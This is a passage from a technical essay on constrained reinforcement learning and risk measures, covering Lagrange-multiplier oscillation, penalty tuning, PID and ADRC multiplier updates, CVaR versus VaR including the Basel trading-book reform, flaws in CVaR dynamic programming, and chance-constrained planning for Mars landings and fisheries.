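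Paternain and colleagues extend the result to neural networks. If a network can approximate every policy with an error of at most $\epsilon$, the dual optimum falls short of $P^*$ by at most an amount proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. They acknowledge that common networks are less flexible, usually outputting only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Their convergence proof also assumes that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm comes close to the best policy for every value of the multiplier.

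Even then, the proof shows only that $d(\lambda)$, an estimate of the best achievable reward, converges. It does not show that the final policy earns that reward or meets the limit.

### When the right price fits every policy

A single decision between two actions is enough to show the difference. Action A has reward 1 and cost 1, action B has reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. If the policy picks A with probability $p$, its reward and its cost are both $p$, so the best permitted policy tosses a fair coin and earns 0.5. The Lagrangian is

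$$L(p,\lambda) = p - \lambda(p - 0.5) = p(1-\lambda) + 0.5\lambda.$$

When the price $\lambda$ is below 1, the best response is to always pick A, and when it is above 1, the best response is to always pick B. The bound $d(\lambda)$ is therefore the larger of $1 - 0.5\lambda$ and $0.5\lambda$. Its lowest value, reached at $\lambda = 1$, is 0.5. This equals the reward of the fair coin, so the duality gap is zero. But the engineer cannot choose a policy from the optimal price alone, because at $\lambda = 1$ the term with $p$ disappears and every policy scores 0.5, including the one that always picks A and incurs twice the permitted cost.

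If the alternating updates start from $\lambda = 0.05$ with $\eta = 0.2$, the policy picks A for ten rounds while $\lambda$ climbs to 1.05. It then picks B, which lowers $\lambda$ to 0.95, and alternates between A and B from then on. The average cost over all rounds approaches the limit of 0.5, but no single round produces the fair coin. Once the alternation starts, stopping training after an even number of rounds leaves a policy that breaks the limit every time, and stopping one round later leaves a policy that earns nothing.

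Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same behaviour in a patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. When both multipliers equal 1, every policy is optimal. At any other values, the method can return a policy that neglects at least one region. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be common, because an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a constrained one often needs randomness. At least two different policies must then be optimal at the optimal multipliers.

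One remedy is to keep every policy from training and draw one at random for each use. This reproduces the average over rounds, but storing thousands of networks is impractical, and averaging their parameters does not average their behaviour. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give the policy the current multiplier as an input and keep updating it after training. The multiplier then tracks how far the system has fallen behind its requirements, much as the remaining budget did in the previous section. They prove that the long-run average in each run meets the limit with probability one, though good periods can still offset bad ones.

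These ties also depend on the limit being positive. If the limit in the two-action example is zero, every price above 1 makes B the only best response. The price rises until it passes 1 and then stays above it, so training ends with the safe policy. A strict limit is easier for the method here than a lax one. The theorem does not cover a limit of zero, because no policy can have a cost below zero and Slater's condition therefore fails, but linear programming gives the same zero gap for finite problems. In practice, the trouble with a limit of zero is that the price can never fall. In a noisy task with occasional accidents, each accident raises the price further, and a very high price can stop the system from learning the task at all.

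### A limit that no fixed penalty reaches

Ramirez and colleagues use a one-variable problem to show how a fixed penalty can fail completely. The system chooses a number $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ to minimize its loss, $\cos x$, while keeping its harm, $\sin x$, at or below 0.5. A larger $x$ means less loss and more harm, so the best choice is the largest permitted value, $x = \pi/6$, which gives a loss of about 0.87.

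With a fixed penalty $c$, the system minimizes $\cos x + c\sin x$ instead. The graph of this function is an arch for every $c$, so its lowest point is at one of the ends. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $x = \pi/2$, where the harm is 1, twice the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at $x = 0$, where there is no harm but the loss is 1. At $c = 1$ the two ends tie. No value of $c$ puts the minimum at $x = \pi/6$, and even the correct Lagrange multiplier for this problem, about 0.58, puts it at $x = \pi/2$.

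Here the duality gap is not zero, because the best lower bound from any multiplier is 0.5 and the true optimum is 0.87. The gap closes if the system may choose at random and the limit applies only to average harm. A coin toss between the two ends has an average loss of 0.5 and an average harm of 0.5, so it meets the relaxed limit with a lower loss than $\pi/6$. But half the time it causes twice the permitted harm. Constrained reinforcement learning has a zero duality gap because it allows the same averaging.

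For the same reason, this objection is weaker in reinforcement learning than in ordinary deep learning. Paternain and colleagues note that when policies may be random, fixed weights and explicit limits give the same set of best trade-offs between reward and safety. The remaining problem is that several policies tie for best at the right multiplier.

Ramirez and colleagues found that learning the multiplier with plain alternating updates does not solve the example either. Depending on the limit, $x$ circles the solution or gets stuck at an endpoint. The method reached the right answer at every limit they tried only after they damped the multiplier updates, so that the multiplier responds to the current violation as well as the accumulated total.

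Their other objections apply even where a suitable penalty exists. One is that finding it can take many training runs. They trained a small image classifier that had to switch off at least half of its connections, and needed seven full training runs to find a penalty that brought it within one percentage point of that target. In another experiment, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the 20 penalties they tried on a grid came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier method, 15 came that close, and the method reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the closest penalty. They concede that a finer grid might well have contained a good penalty. But a bad penalty changes the problem being solved, while a bad step size usually makes training slow. Learning the multiplier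 added about 5% to the running time in one experiment and under 2% in another.

They also object that a penalty hides decisions about safety. A team that raises the permitted rate of unsafe answers from zero to 1% has visibly changed the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight can have the same effect, but it looks like routine tuning, and there is no stated limit to check the result against.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit many problems. Some quantities are preferences with no natural threshold, so a hard limit on them would be arbitrary. Penalties work with standard training software, and moderate tuning often gives acceptable results. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge. A limit that holds on training data may also fail on new data, though penalties have the same weakness. These seem good reasons to use a penalty for something like smooth steering, but not for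 a requirement that nobody is willing to trade away, because the requirement would then be defined by what is easy to train.

### Oscillation and attempts to stop it

The main early evidence for multipliers came from Safety Gym, where Ray, Achiam and Amodei found that algorithms with a learned multiplier did better than Constrained Policy Optimization. That method is designed to satisfy the limit at every update by solving a small approximate problem. The result was notable because Achiam was also the lead author of the method, and the multiplier algorithms are much simpler.

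Later results are more mixed. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared twelve algorithms on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. In all four navigation tasks, which resemble the original Safety Gym, the multiplier version of PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) ended with a lower cost than Constrained Policy Optimization, by margins ranging from under one unit to more than seven. Its average cost was still above the limit in two of the four. In two walking tasks, Constrained Policy Optimization had the lower cost, 18 to 20 compared with 24 to 25, and earned almost as much reward.

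The known weakness of multipliers is that they react late. A multiplier is a running total of past violations, except that it cannot go below zero, so it is still low when the policy first becomes unsafe and still high after the policy has recovered. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained an agent on the patrol task in 400,000 trials of ten steps each. Late in training, at about trial 382,000, the multiplier crossed the value at which the agent should have changed its behaviour, but the agent did not change it until about trial 390,000. The multiplier kept rising in the meantime, which made the next overcorrection larger.

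Engineers know this problem from thermostats and cruise control, and the best-known repair comes from there. A PID controller sets the price from three quantities: the current violation, the running total and the rate of change. If $g_t$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, then

$$\lambda_t = \max\left(0,\ K_p\,g_t + K_i\sum_{\tau\le t} g_\tau + K_d\,(g_t - g_{t-1})\right).$$

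The plain multiplier has only the middle term. The first term reacts at once, and the last raises the multiplier when costs are rising, even before they reach the limit. The engineer has to choose the three weights.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that weights that work for one task often fail on another. The paper replaces PID with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC continually estimates how much of the change in cost comes from influences outside the controller's model, such as noise and shifts in the policy, and corrects the multiplier accordingly. The paper tests the three kinds of multiplier update with four standard learning algorithms. The table shows how often training violated the limit on two simulated driving tasks.

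| Learning algorithm and task | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pushing a box | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, racing to a goal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, pushing a box | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, racing to a goal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG, pushing a box | 66% | 52% | 47% |
| DDPG, racing to a goal | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3, pushing a box | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| TD3, racing to a goal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

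ADRC had the lowest violation rate in every row, but its best result was still 29%, and it barely helped two algorithms on the racing task. Part of the improvement comes from a temporary target, which starts at the policy's current cost and gradually moves down to the real limit. When the researchers removed this moving target in a test with PPO on the racing task, the violation rate rose from 33% to 65%. The looser early target reduced violations of the real limit overall because it kept the multiplier from shooting up and overcorrecting.

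On a simulated swimming task, replacing PID with ADRC also reduced the final policy's violation rate, from 28% to 14% with PPO and from 38% to 12% with TRPO. With TRPO, the reward rose as well.

Belouadah and colleagues start from a different cause of overshooting. The same increase in price can have a small effect on one policy and a large effect on another, depending on how steeply cost changes with the policy's parameters. Their method, CSPO, adds a temporary surcharge to the price whenever the policy is over the limit:

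$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\,g)}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2},$$

where $\nabla g$ is the gradient of the violation and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the cost is 10 over the limit and $\alpha$ is 0.3. If the gradient has length 1, a given step changes the cost only a little, and the surcharge is 3. If it has length 5, the surcharge is 0.12. The surcharge vanishes when the policy meets the limit, so the constrained problem keeps the same solutions.

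On a task in which a simple robot drives to goals, CSPO took an average of 3.1 training epochs to get back under the limit after a violation, compared with 7.1 for the plain multiplier and 6.5 for PID. It also had fewer violations, with 66 compared with 112 for the plain multiplier and 144 for PID. But on a button-pressing task CSPO had more violations than the plain multiplier, 104 to 83, and on one walking task they were level at about 122. On the driving task, PID earned a reward of 6, while the plain multiplier earned 22. Differences in tuning could explain some of PID's poor results, but sensitivity to tuning is itself one of the main complaints about PID.

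### One price for each state

All these repairs concern a single multiplier for a limit on a single average. Zhang, Yang and colleagues want a limit that holds at every step from every starting state, which requires a separate multiplier for each state. A single multiplier averaged over all states makes the system too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. Because a robot can be in infinitely many states, a neural network has to learn to output the multiplier for any given state.

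Networks that assign a multiplier to each state oscillate even more than a single multiplier does. Because a network generalizes, an excessive multiplier at the edge of a cliff also raises the multipliers on the safe path nearby. Once the policy learns to avoid the cliff, the training data no longer include it, and the network can stop assigning it a high multiplier.

Zhang and colleagues make two changes. They add a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately while the price catches up. They also stop adjusting the network's parameters directly in proportion to violations. Instead, they calculate what the new price in each state should be,

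$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x) = \max\left(0,\ \lambda(x) + \rho F(x)\right),$$

and train the network to reproduce it. Here $\rho$ is the weight of the squared penalty, and $F(x)$ is at most zero exactly when the system will stay safe from state $x$ onwards. They report better safety and higher reward than earlier methods, with steadier training. The stricter definition is therefore trainable with the same basic idea, but it needs an extra network and more machinery to keep that network stable.

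### What the method does to the definition

A learned multiplier keeps the same limit on average cost in the update rule, and under the conditions of the theorem the best achievable reward does not change. A fixed penalty replaces the limit with a preference for lower cost. Learned multipliers do weaken enforcement, however, because the policy can be over the limit for much of training, and whether the final policy complies may depend on when training stopped.

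The larger effect probably comes earlier, when researchers decide which constraints to consider. A multiplier method needs a violation that it can estimate from runs and reduce by following a gradient, and expected sums of costs meet both requirements. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) wanted a robot to stay inside a safe region for a whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, they explain that they saw no straightforward way to optimize a policy under that constraint, so they limited the average share of time spent outside the region instead.

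On its own, this is a severe relaxation. With episodes of 100 steps and $\delta = 0.05$, a policy may spend 5% of its time outside the region, or five steps in every episode. The researchers therefore tightened the limit by dividing $\delta$ by the number of steps. The policy may then average only 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, which by Boole's inequality guarantees the original chance constraint for episodes of fixed length. The same algorithm handles both versions because only the value of the limit changes.

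The tightened version is a conservative approximation, so it can reject policies that the original constraint would accept. For example, it rejects a policy that leaves the region for ten steps in 2% of episodes, because that averages 0.2 unsafe steps per episode. It is also harder to check, since the algorithm has to measure an event that may occur only once in 2,000 steps. For tasks without a fixed end, where later steps count for less, the guarantee holds only up to a chosen time, and extending it requires an even tighter limit.

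## Conditional value-at-risk in place of the worst case

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Limiting it is a compromise between limiting the average loss and limiting the worst-case loss. CVaR comes from finance, but the same definition works when the loss measures collisions or toxicity instead of money.

### Four measures of one loss

Suppose an investment loses nothing with probability 0.90, loses 10 with probability 0.09 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.01. The mean loss is 10.9 and the worst case is 1,000.

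Value-at-risk (VaR) at the 95% level is the smallest threshold that covers the loss at least 95% of the time. Suppose the loss is zero 90% of the time, 10 another 9% of the time, and larger in the remaining 1%. The VaR is 10, because a threshold of 10 covers 99% of cases and any lower threshold covers only 90%. It would still be 10 if the largest loss were a million, because VaR marks where the worst 5% of cases begins and does not measure how large the losses are beyond that point.

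CVaR at the 95% level averages the losses in the worst 5%. The loss of 1,000 takes up one percentage point of that 5%, and losses of 10 fill the other four:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 1000 + 0.04 \times 10}{0.05} = 208.$$

Only four of the nine percentage points with a loss of 10 count here. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) point out in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* that distributions in which an outcome may need to be split this way matter in practice, because so many models rely on scenarios and finite samples.

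The measure becomes more cautious as the fraction, written $\alpha$ below, gets smaller. For $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the mean, 10.9. Over the worst half of outcomes it is 21.8, over the worst tenth it is 109, and for any fraction of 1% or less it equals the worst case.

### A formula that leads to a linear program

CVaR looks awkward to optimize, because a different decision can put different outcomes in the worst 5%. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, got around this by writing CVaR as the result of a minimization. For a loss $L$,

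$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,L-\eta)\big]\right\}.$$

One can think of $\eta$ as money set aside in advance, with every unit of loss beyond it costing $1/\alpha$, which is 20 when $\alpha = 0.05$. Setting aside one more unit costs 1 and saves 20 whenever the loss is larger than $\eta$. This lowers the expected cost as long as the loss exceeds $\eta$ more than 5% of the time, so the best $\eta$ is the VaR. At that value, the second term is the average amount by which losses in the worst 5% exceed the VaR, so adding the VaR gives the average loss in the worst 5%. In the example, the expression equals 218 at $\eta = 0$, 208 at $\eta = 10$ and 1,000 at $\eta = 1000$.

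Now suppose an investor divides a budget among several assets and has $N$ equally likely scenarios for their returns. Let $x_i$ be the share of the budget in asset $i$, and let $\ell_j(x)$ be the loss in scenario $j$, which is a linear function of the shares. The investor solves

$$\min_{x,\,\eta,\,u}\ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad u_j \ge \ell_j(x) - \eta,\quad u_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_i x_i = 1,\quad x_i \ge 0.$$

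The minimization pushes each $u_j$ down to the larger of its two lower bounds, which is $\max(0, \ell_j(x)-\eta)$. The problem is linear, so standard software can solve it. With 100 assets and 1,000 scenarios, it has 1,101 variables. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) extends the method to maximizing expected return under CVaR limits. An investor can set several limits at different levels to shape the whole distribution of losses.

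Minimizing VaR instead means choosing which 50 of the 1,000 scenarios to ignore, and there are about $10^{85}$ ways to do that. Solvers don't try them all, but the problem is not convex, and large cases can be very slow to solve. In their 2002 paper, Rockafellar and Uryasev credit the linear version with making practical many large calculations that might otherwise be out of reach.

Minimizing the worst-case loss over the same scenarios is no harder, though. The investor minimizes a number $t$ subject to $t \ge \ell_j(x)$ for every $j$, which is a smaller linear program than the one for CVaR. Computational ease can therefore explain the choice of CVaR over VaR, but not the choice of CVaR over the worst case for a single decision with listed scenarios.

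### Coherence

The other argument for CVaR is that VaR can penalize diversification. In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four axioms for a sensible measure of risk $\rho$. In terms of losses, they are:

- Monotonicity: if one position never loses more than another, its risk is no higher.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss of $c$ raises the risk by $c$.
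- Positive homogeneity: doubling a position doubles its risk, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- Subadditivity: $\rho(L_1 + L_2) \le \rho(L_1) + \rho(L_2)$, so combining two positions creates no extra risk.

VaR satisfies the first three and fails the last. Suppose each of two independent borrowers has a 4% chance of default, which would cost the lender 100. Each loan alone has a 95% VaR of zero, because a default happens less than 5% of the time. But the chance of at least one default is 7.84%, so the VaR of the two loans together is 100. The CVaR is 80 for each loan alone and about 103 for the two together, which is less than the sum of 160.

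An optimizer will exploit this flaw. A lender that has 100 to lend and must keep the VaR at zero can lend it all to one borrower but can't lend 50 to each of two.

Subadditivity, the property that rewards diversification, also helps make the optimization tractable, because together with positive homogeneity it implies convexity. The risk of a half-and-half mixture is then at most the average of the two risks. Here the more convenient definition was also better on the merits than the one it replaced. But coherence does not determine how cautious a measure should be, since the mean and the worst case also satisfy all four axioms.

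### Why bank regulators changed measures

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for the capital that banks must hold against losses. Since 1996, banks have been able to calculate the requirement for their trading with their own models, which used VaR. According to Mondaq's *Basel Committee issues consultative document on review of trading book capital requirements*, the Committee acknowledged that the choice of VaR owed much to historical precedent and industry practice.

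After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, because it "better captures 'tail risk'". In the second version (2013), the Committee added that the old VaR rule had encouraged banks to take on tail risk. For example, a bank could earn steady fees by insuring others against a disaster with a probability of 0.5%, and the possible loss would not appear in its 99% VaR.

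The Committee replaced VaR at the 99% level with expected shortfall at 97.5%. It expected the new measure to capture a broadly similar amount of risk and give more stable results, often less sensitive to extreme observations. If losses follow a normal distribution, the two measures are almost identical, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. The change therefore matters mainly for positions whose extreme losses are larger or more frequent than under a normal distribution.

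None of these reasons concerns ease of optimization. The practical dispute was over backtesting, or comparing a model's forecasts with what later happened. Backtesting VaR takes little more than counting the days when losses exceed it. For a correct 99% VaR, there should be about 2.5 such days in 250 trading days. Under the current standard, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, up to four such days are acceptable, five to nine raise the bank's capital requirement, and ten or more lead to the largest increase or the loss of permission to use the model.

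Expected shortfall is harder to check because it depends on the size of the losses, and the worst 2.5% of a trading year is only about six days. Paul Embrechts, a mathematician at ETH Zürich, argued in *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant* that the Committee should keep VaR for this reason. Part of the objection was that statisticians can score VaR forecasts so that the true value is the best forecast on average, but no such score exists for expected shortfall alone.

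The Committee went ahead with expected shortfall but kept VaR for the backtests. Carver observes in *Back-testing expected shortfall* that these tests ignore the size of losses in the tail, although capturing those losses was the main reason for the change. A loss just above the VaR and a loss that ruins the bank each count as one exception. Researchers have since proposed direct tests of expected shortfall, but the current standard still counts VaR exceptions. Sherif's *Expected shortfall* introduces three tests from the financial firm MSCI. *Cutting Edge introduction* describes another approach, which compares the scores of a bank's model with those of the regulator's standard formula. This comparison is possible because VaR and expected shortfall can be scored as a pair.

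The 2013 proposal also relied on convenience in choosing a measure for default risk, the danger that a borrower or bond issuer fails to pay. It kept VaR, at the 99.9% level, because expected shortfall that far into the tail "might be too unstable". But defaults are rare and large, and VaR does not capture that kind of loss.

Few banks may end up calculating expected shortfall for their capital requirements, since they can use a standardised formula instead. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which are already subject to the new rules, both chose the formula. Risk managers expect a planned reform to increase the use of internal models only slightly, according to *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026). In the European Union, the new requirements were due in January 2027,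 but the European Commission decided to delay them by three years to see what the United States and Britain do, according to *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (Reuters, 2026). Expected shortfall still has an indirect influence, because the Committee planned to set the standardised formula's risk weights with the same method.

### Stricter than one target and weaker than another

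Suppose a chance constraint allows the loss to exceed a limit $b$ at most 5% of the time. This is the same as requiring the 95% VaR to be at most $b$. CVaR is never below VaR, so any policy whose 95% CVaR is at most $b$ meets the constraint. Rockafellar and Uryasev likewise note that a portfolio with a low CVaR must also have a low VaR.

The minimization formula shows how the approximation works. If the CVaR is below $b$, then some $\eta < b$ satisfies

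$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(0,\,L-\eta)}{b-\eta}\right] \le \alpha.$$

The fraction inside the brackets is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever the loss exceeds $b$. Its average is therefore at least the probability of exceeding $b$. CVaR thus replaces the 0-or-1 indicator of whether the loss is too large with a sloping line that lies above it, which makes it a conservative approximation. In the investment example with $b = 50$, the investment satisfies the chance constraint, since the loss exceeds 50 in only 1% of outcomes, but its CVaR of 208 is far over the limit.

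A CVaR limit is a relaxation of the requirement that the loss never exceed $b$. With $b = 300$, it accepts the investment even though the investment loses 1,000 one time in a hundred. Anyone who calls a CVaR limit "risk-averse" therefore has to say which target it stands in for. Like a limit on the average, a CVaR limit is equivalent to a worst-case limit when losses are never negative and the limit is zero.

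CVaR still averages within the tail. A loss of 208 in every outcome in the worst 5% has the same CVaR as the mixture of 10 and 1,000. If a loss of 1,000 means bankruptcy or death, most people would not treat the two as equally safe.

There is still a good case for CVaR when the worst case cannot guide a decision. If losses are normally distributed, they have no upper bound, so every risky portfolio has an infinite worst case. Everyday choices raise a similar problem. Suppose a fatal crash counts as a loss of 1,000,000, and the chance of one on a given trip is one in a million for a sober driver and one in 10,000 for a drunk driver. Both drivers have the same worst case, and staying at home doesn't avoid the problem, since a house fire can also be fatal. CVaR does distinguish the two drivers, because over the worst 1% of trips it is 100 for the sober driver and 10,000 for the drunk one.

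A designer can make a worst-case rule usable again by limiting which events or models count, but the rule's strength then depends on what the designer leaves out. CVaR keeps every event and makes the compromise explicit in $\alpha$. CVaR seems preferable when probabilities are roughly known and some harm is unavoidable. The argument for a limit of zero still applies to harms that a system can avoid.

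### CVaR over many steps

The linear program above handles a single decision. Engineers usually solve problems with many steps by dynamic programming, which starts at the last step and works backwards, storing the best value obtainable from each state. This works for expected reward because the average over whole runs is a weighted average of the averages from each next state. CVaR does not combine this way, because the worst 5% of all runs may include 50% of the runs that pass through a dangerous state and none of those that pass through a safe one.

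In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed to store a separate value for each state and each risk level, meaning the fraction of outcomes that currently counts as the tail. The method builds on an exact formula. With rewards $R$ instead of losses, CVaR is the average over the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of rewards, and higher is better. If the next state is $s$ with probability $p_s$, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[R] = \min_{\zeta}\ \sum_s \zeta_s\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}[R \mid s].$$

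$\zeta_s$ is the share of the tail that comes from state $s$. The shares add up to 1, and $\alpha\zeta_s$ cannot exceed $p_s$, since the tail can't contain more runs through a state than occur in total. One can picture an adversary who chooses the shares to make the result as bad as possible.

The formula is correct for a fixed policy. Chow and colleagues also used it to search for the best policy, by picking the best action separately for each state and risk level. Several later papers built on this method, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved that the method does not always find the best policy.

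Their counterexample has two equally likely starting states and $\alpha = 0.5$. The first state offers a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that earns $-50$ with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The second state always earns 10. A policy that takes the safe action earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, so its worst half averages 0. The worst half for a policy that takes the risky action contains all of the $-50$ outcomes and some of the 10s, and averages $-14$. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

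The error comes from the order of the choices. In reality, the system commits to a policy and the adversary then chooses the shares. The decomposition lets the system respond to the adversary. If $\zeta$ is the share of the tail from the first state, the two policies score

$$\text{safe: } 10 - 10\zeta, \qquad \text{risky: } \max(10 - 60\zeta,\ 90\zeta - 50).$$

Against the safe policy, the adversary would choose $\zeta = 1$, for a score of 0. But in the decomposition the system would then switch to the risky action, which scores 40 at $\zeta = 1$. The adversary therefore does best by choosing $\zeta = 0.6$, where both actions score 4. No actual policy can achieve a score of 4, because no system sees $\zeta$ before it acts. Because the actions tie, the calculation also gives no reason to avoid the risky one, whose true CVaR is $-14$. Storing values for more finely spaced risk levels does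 not help, since the equation itself is false.

Hau and colleagues show that a similar decomposition does find the best policy for VaR, because the formula for VaR maximizes over risk levels instead of minimizing. Choosing the policy and choosing the levels are then both maximizations, so their order makes no difference. VaR is therefore easier to optimize than CVaR here, although CVaR was much easier to optimize for portfolios.

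Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain when the method of Chow and colleagues fails. They prove that, for deterministic policies that depend on the risk level, the stored value is never below the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. The stored value equals the true CVaR only if every point in every run can be assigned a risk level that matches both the true tail and the actions taken.

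They illustrate this with another example from Hau and colleagues, again with $\alpha = 0.5$. The method returns a policy that takes the cautious action in a certain state if the risk level there is at most 0.5 and gambles if it is higher. The calculation puts the level at 0.5, so the policy is cautious. But then every run through that state belongs to the worst half, which makes the correct level 1. At level 1 the policy would have gambled, so no consistent assignment exists.

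The same example shows that a single calculation cannot give the best policy for every initial risk level, which had been a major attraction of the method. For initial levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the best policies take three different actions in the same state, even though the tracked level is 0.5 in all three cases. A policy based only on the state and the tracked level therefore cannot make all three choices. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

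A correct alternative uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. For each value of $\eta$ it tries, the algorithm adds the loss so far to the state and finds the policy with the lowest expected excess over $\eta$. It then keeps the best result. Each value of $\eta$ gives an ordinary average-cost problem, much like the one with the remaining budget in the state. The policy and $\eta$ are both chosen by minimizing, so the order of the two choices doesn't affect the result. But like the budget method, this approach needs a large or even infinite number of states, so researchers considered it inefficient and turned to risk levels between 0 and 1. CVaR therefore loses much of its computational advantage over a strict limit on total cost in sequential problems.

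### Estimating a tail from few samples

CVaR is also harder to estimate than a mean. Suppose an analyst has only 100 past outcomes of the investment from the beginning of this section. There is about a 37% chance that none of them is a loss of 1,000, in which case the estimated 95% CVaR is at most 10. There is a similar chance of exactly one such loss, which normally gives an estimate of 208, the true value. Two such losses give about 406. The VaR estimate is more stable, at 10 in about 94% of such samples, because it does not reflect the size of the large loss.

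An optimizer makes this worse, because when it compares many policies on limited data, it tends to favour those whose rare disasters happen not to appear in the sample. Training by gradient descent is also less efficient, because only runs in the tail contribute to the CVaR part of the gradient. At $\alpha = 0.05$, that is 5% of the runs.

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, use a neural network to learn the whole distribution of future costs. They prove that if the network's quantile estimates have a root-mean-square error of $\delta$, the error in the CVaR is at most $\delta/\sqrt{\alpha}$. The bound is therefore ten times as large for the worst 1% of outcomes as for the mean. Limiting the estimated CVaR still gives a tighter guarantee about the tail than limiting the estimated mean. With a cost limit of 25, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1$, a limit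 on the estimated CVaR keeps the true CVaR below about 28, while a limit on the estimated mean guarantees only that it is below 260. However, $\delta$ is unknown in a real task and may be large if the network has seen few accidents.

The method sets the Lagrange multiplier using the CVaR of costs in recent episodes rather than the network's estimate, so an early underestimate of the tail cannot keep the multiplier too low. On ten Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, the method had the lowest average cost in seven, counting one tie, and stayed within the limit in all ten. In a separate comparison, training on the average cost alone often left costs near or above the limit, while training on a smaller worst fraction of outcomes reduced costs without much loss of reward.

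The results are less favourable on the four navigation tasks. In each, at least one method that limited only the average cost also stayed within 25 and earned a higher reward. These comparisons use average costs, so they do not show whether the CVaR method had fewer very bad episodes, which is the main reason to use it. In a driving simulator with random traffic, the researchers set a much stricter limit of 0.1 per episode, and no method met it.

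## Planning problems where the convenient definition is the stricter one

Most of the surrogates so far allow policies that the target rules out. In planning, which means working out a policy in advance from a model of the system, there are several cases of the reverse. The condition researchers wanted was hard to compute with, so they used an easier one that was stricter.

### Counting unsafe steps instead of failures

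Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the atmosphere of Mars, ground operators checked whether the probability of a safe landing was above a set threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, wanted spacecraft to plan under such a threshold by themselves. Because the probability of ever failing does not add up over steps, they limited the expected number of unsafe steps instead. If $N$ is the number of unsafe steps in a run, then

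$$P(N \ge 1) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[N]}{\mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1]} \le \mathbb{E}[N].$$

This formula gives the size of the gap in Boole's inequality. Its denominator, which is at least 1, is the average number of unsafe steps in the runs that have any. If those runs average three unsafe steps, the expected number of unsafe steps is three times the probability of failure.

In tests by Ono and colleagues, the expected number of unsafe steps only slightly overstated the probability of failure. With a 10% limit on a path-planning task, the expected number was 0.087, and 8.05% of 10,000 simulated runs failed. With a 1% limit, the figures were 0.0095 and 0.81%. Failing runs therefore contained only 1.1 to 1.2 unsafe steps on average. Another test simulated a landing on real Martian terrain, with the aim of minimizing how far the rover would have to drive afterwards. Cutting the permitted risk from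 1% to 0.01% raised the expected drive only from 638 to 646 metres.

The landing task had a second source of caution. With a limit of 0.1%, the planner's solution had a risk of only 0.016%. As the penalty for failure rises, the best landing target jumps from one site to another, and no penalty gives a risk between those of the two sites. The same problem with ties affects Lagrange multipliers in general.

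Using Boole's inequality makes the safety limit stricter when failures last longer. Suppose a robot that slides into a ditch needs 50 steps to get out, and its owners accept a 5% chance of it sliding in during each run. If the planner limits the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.05, the probability $p$ of sliding in must satisfy $50p \le 0.05$. The robot may then slide in on at most 0.1% of runs, which is one-fiftieth of the rate its owners accept.

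*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) gives a more realistic example from fishing. The goal is to catch as much as possible over 100 time steps, with at least a 75% probability that the stock never falls below 13 units. Below that level, the stock almost never recovers, so a collapse halfway through adds about 50 unsafe steps. Many policies satisfied the limit on probability, but none could satisfy the limit on the expected number of unsafe steps.

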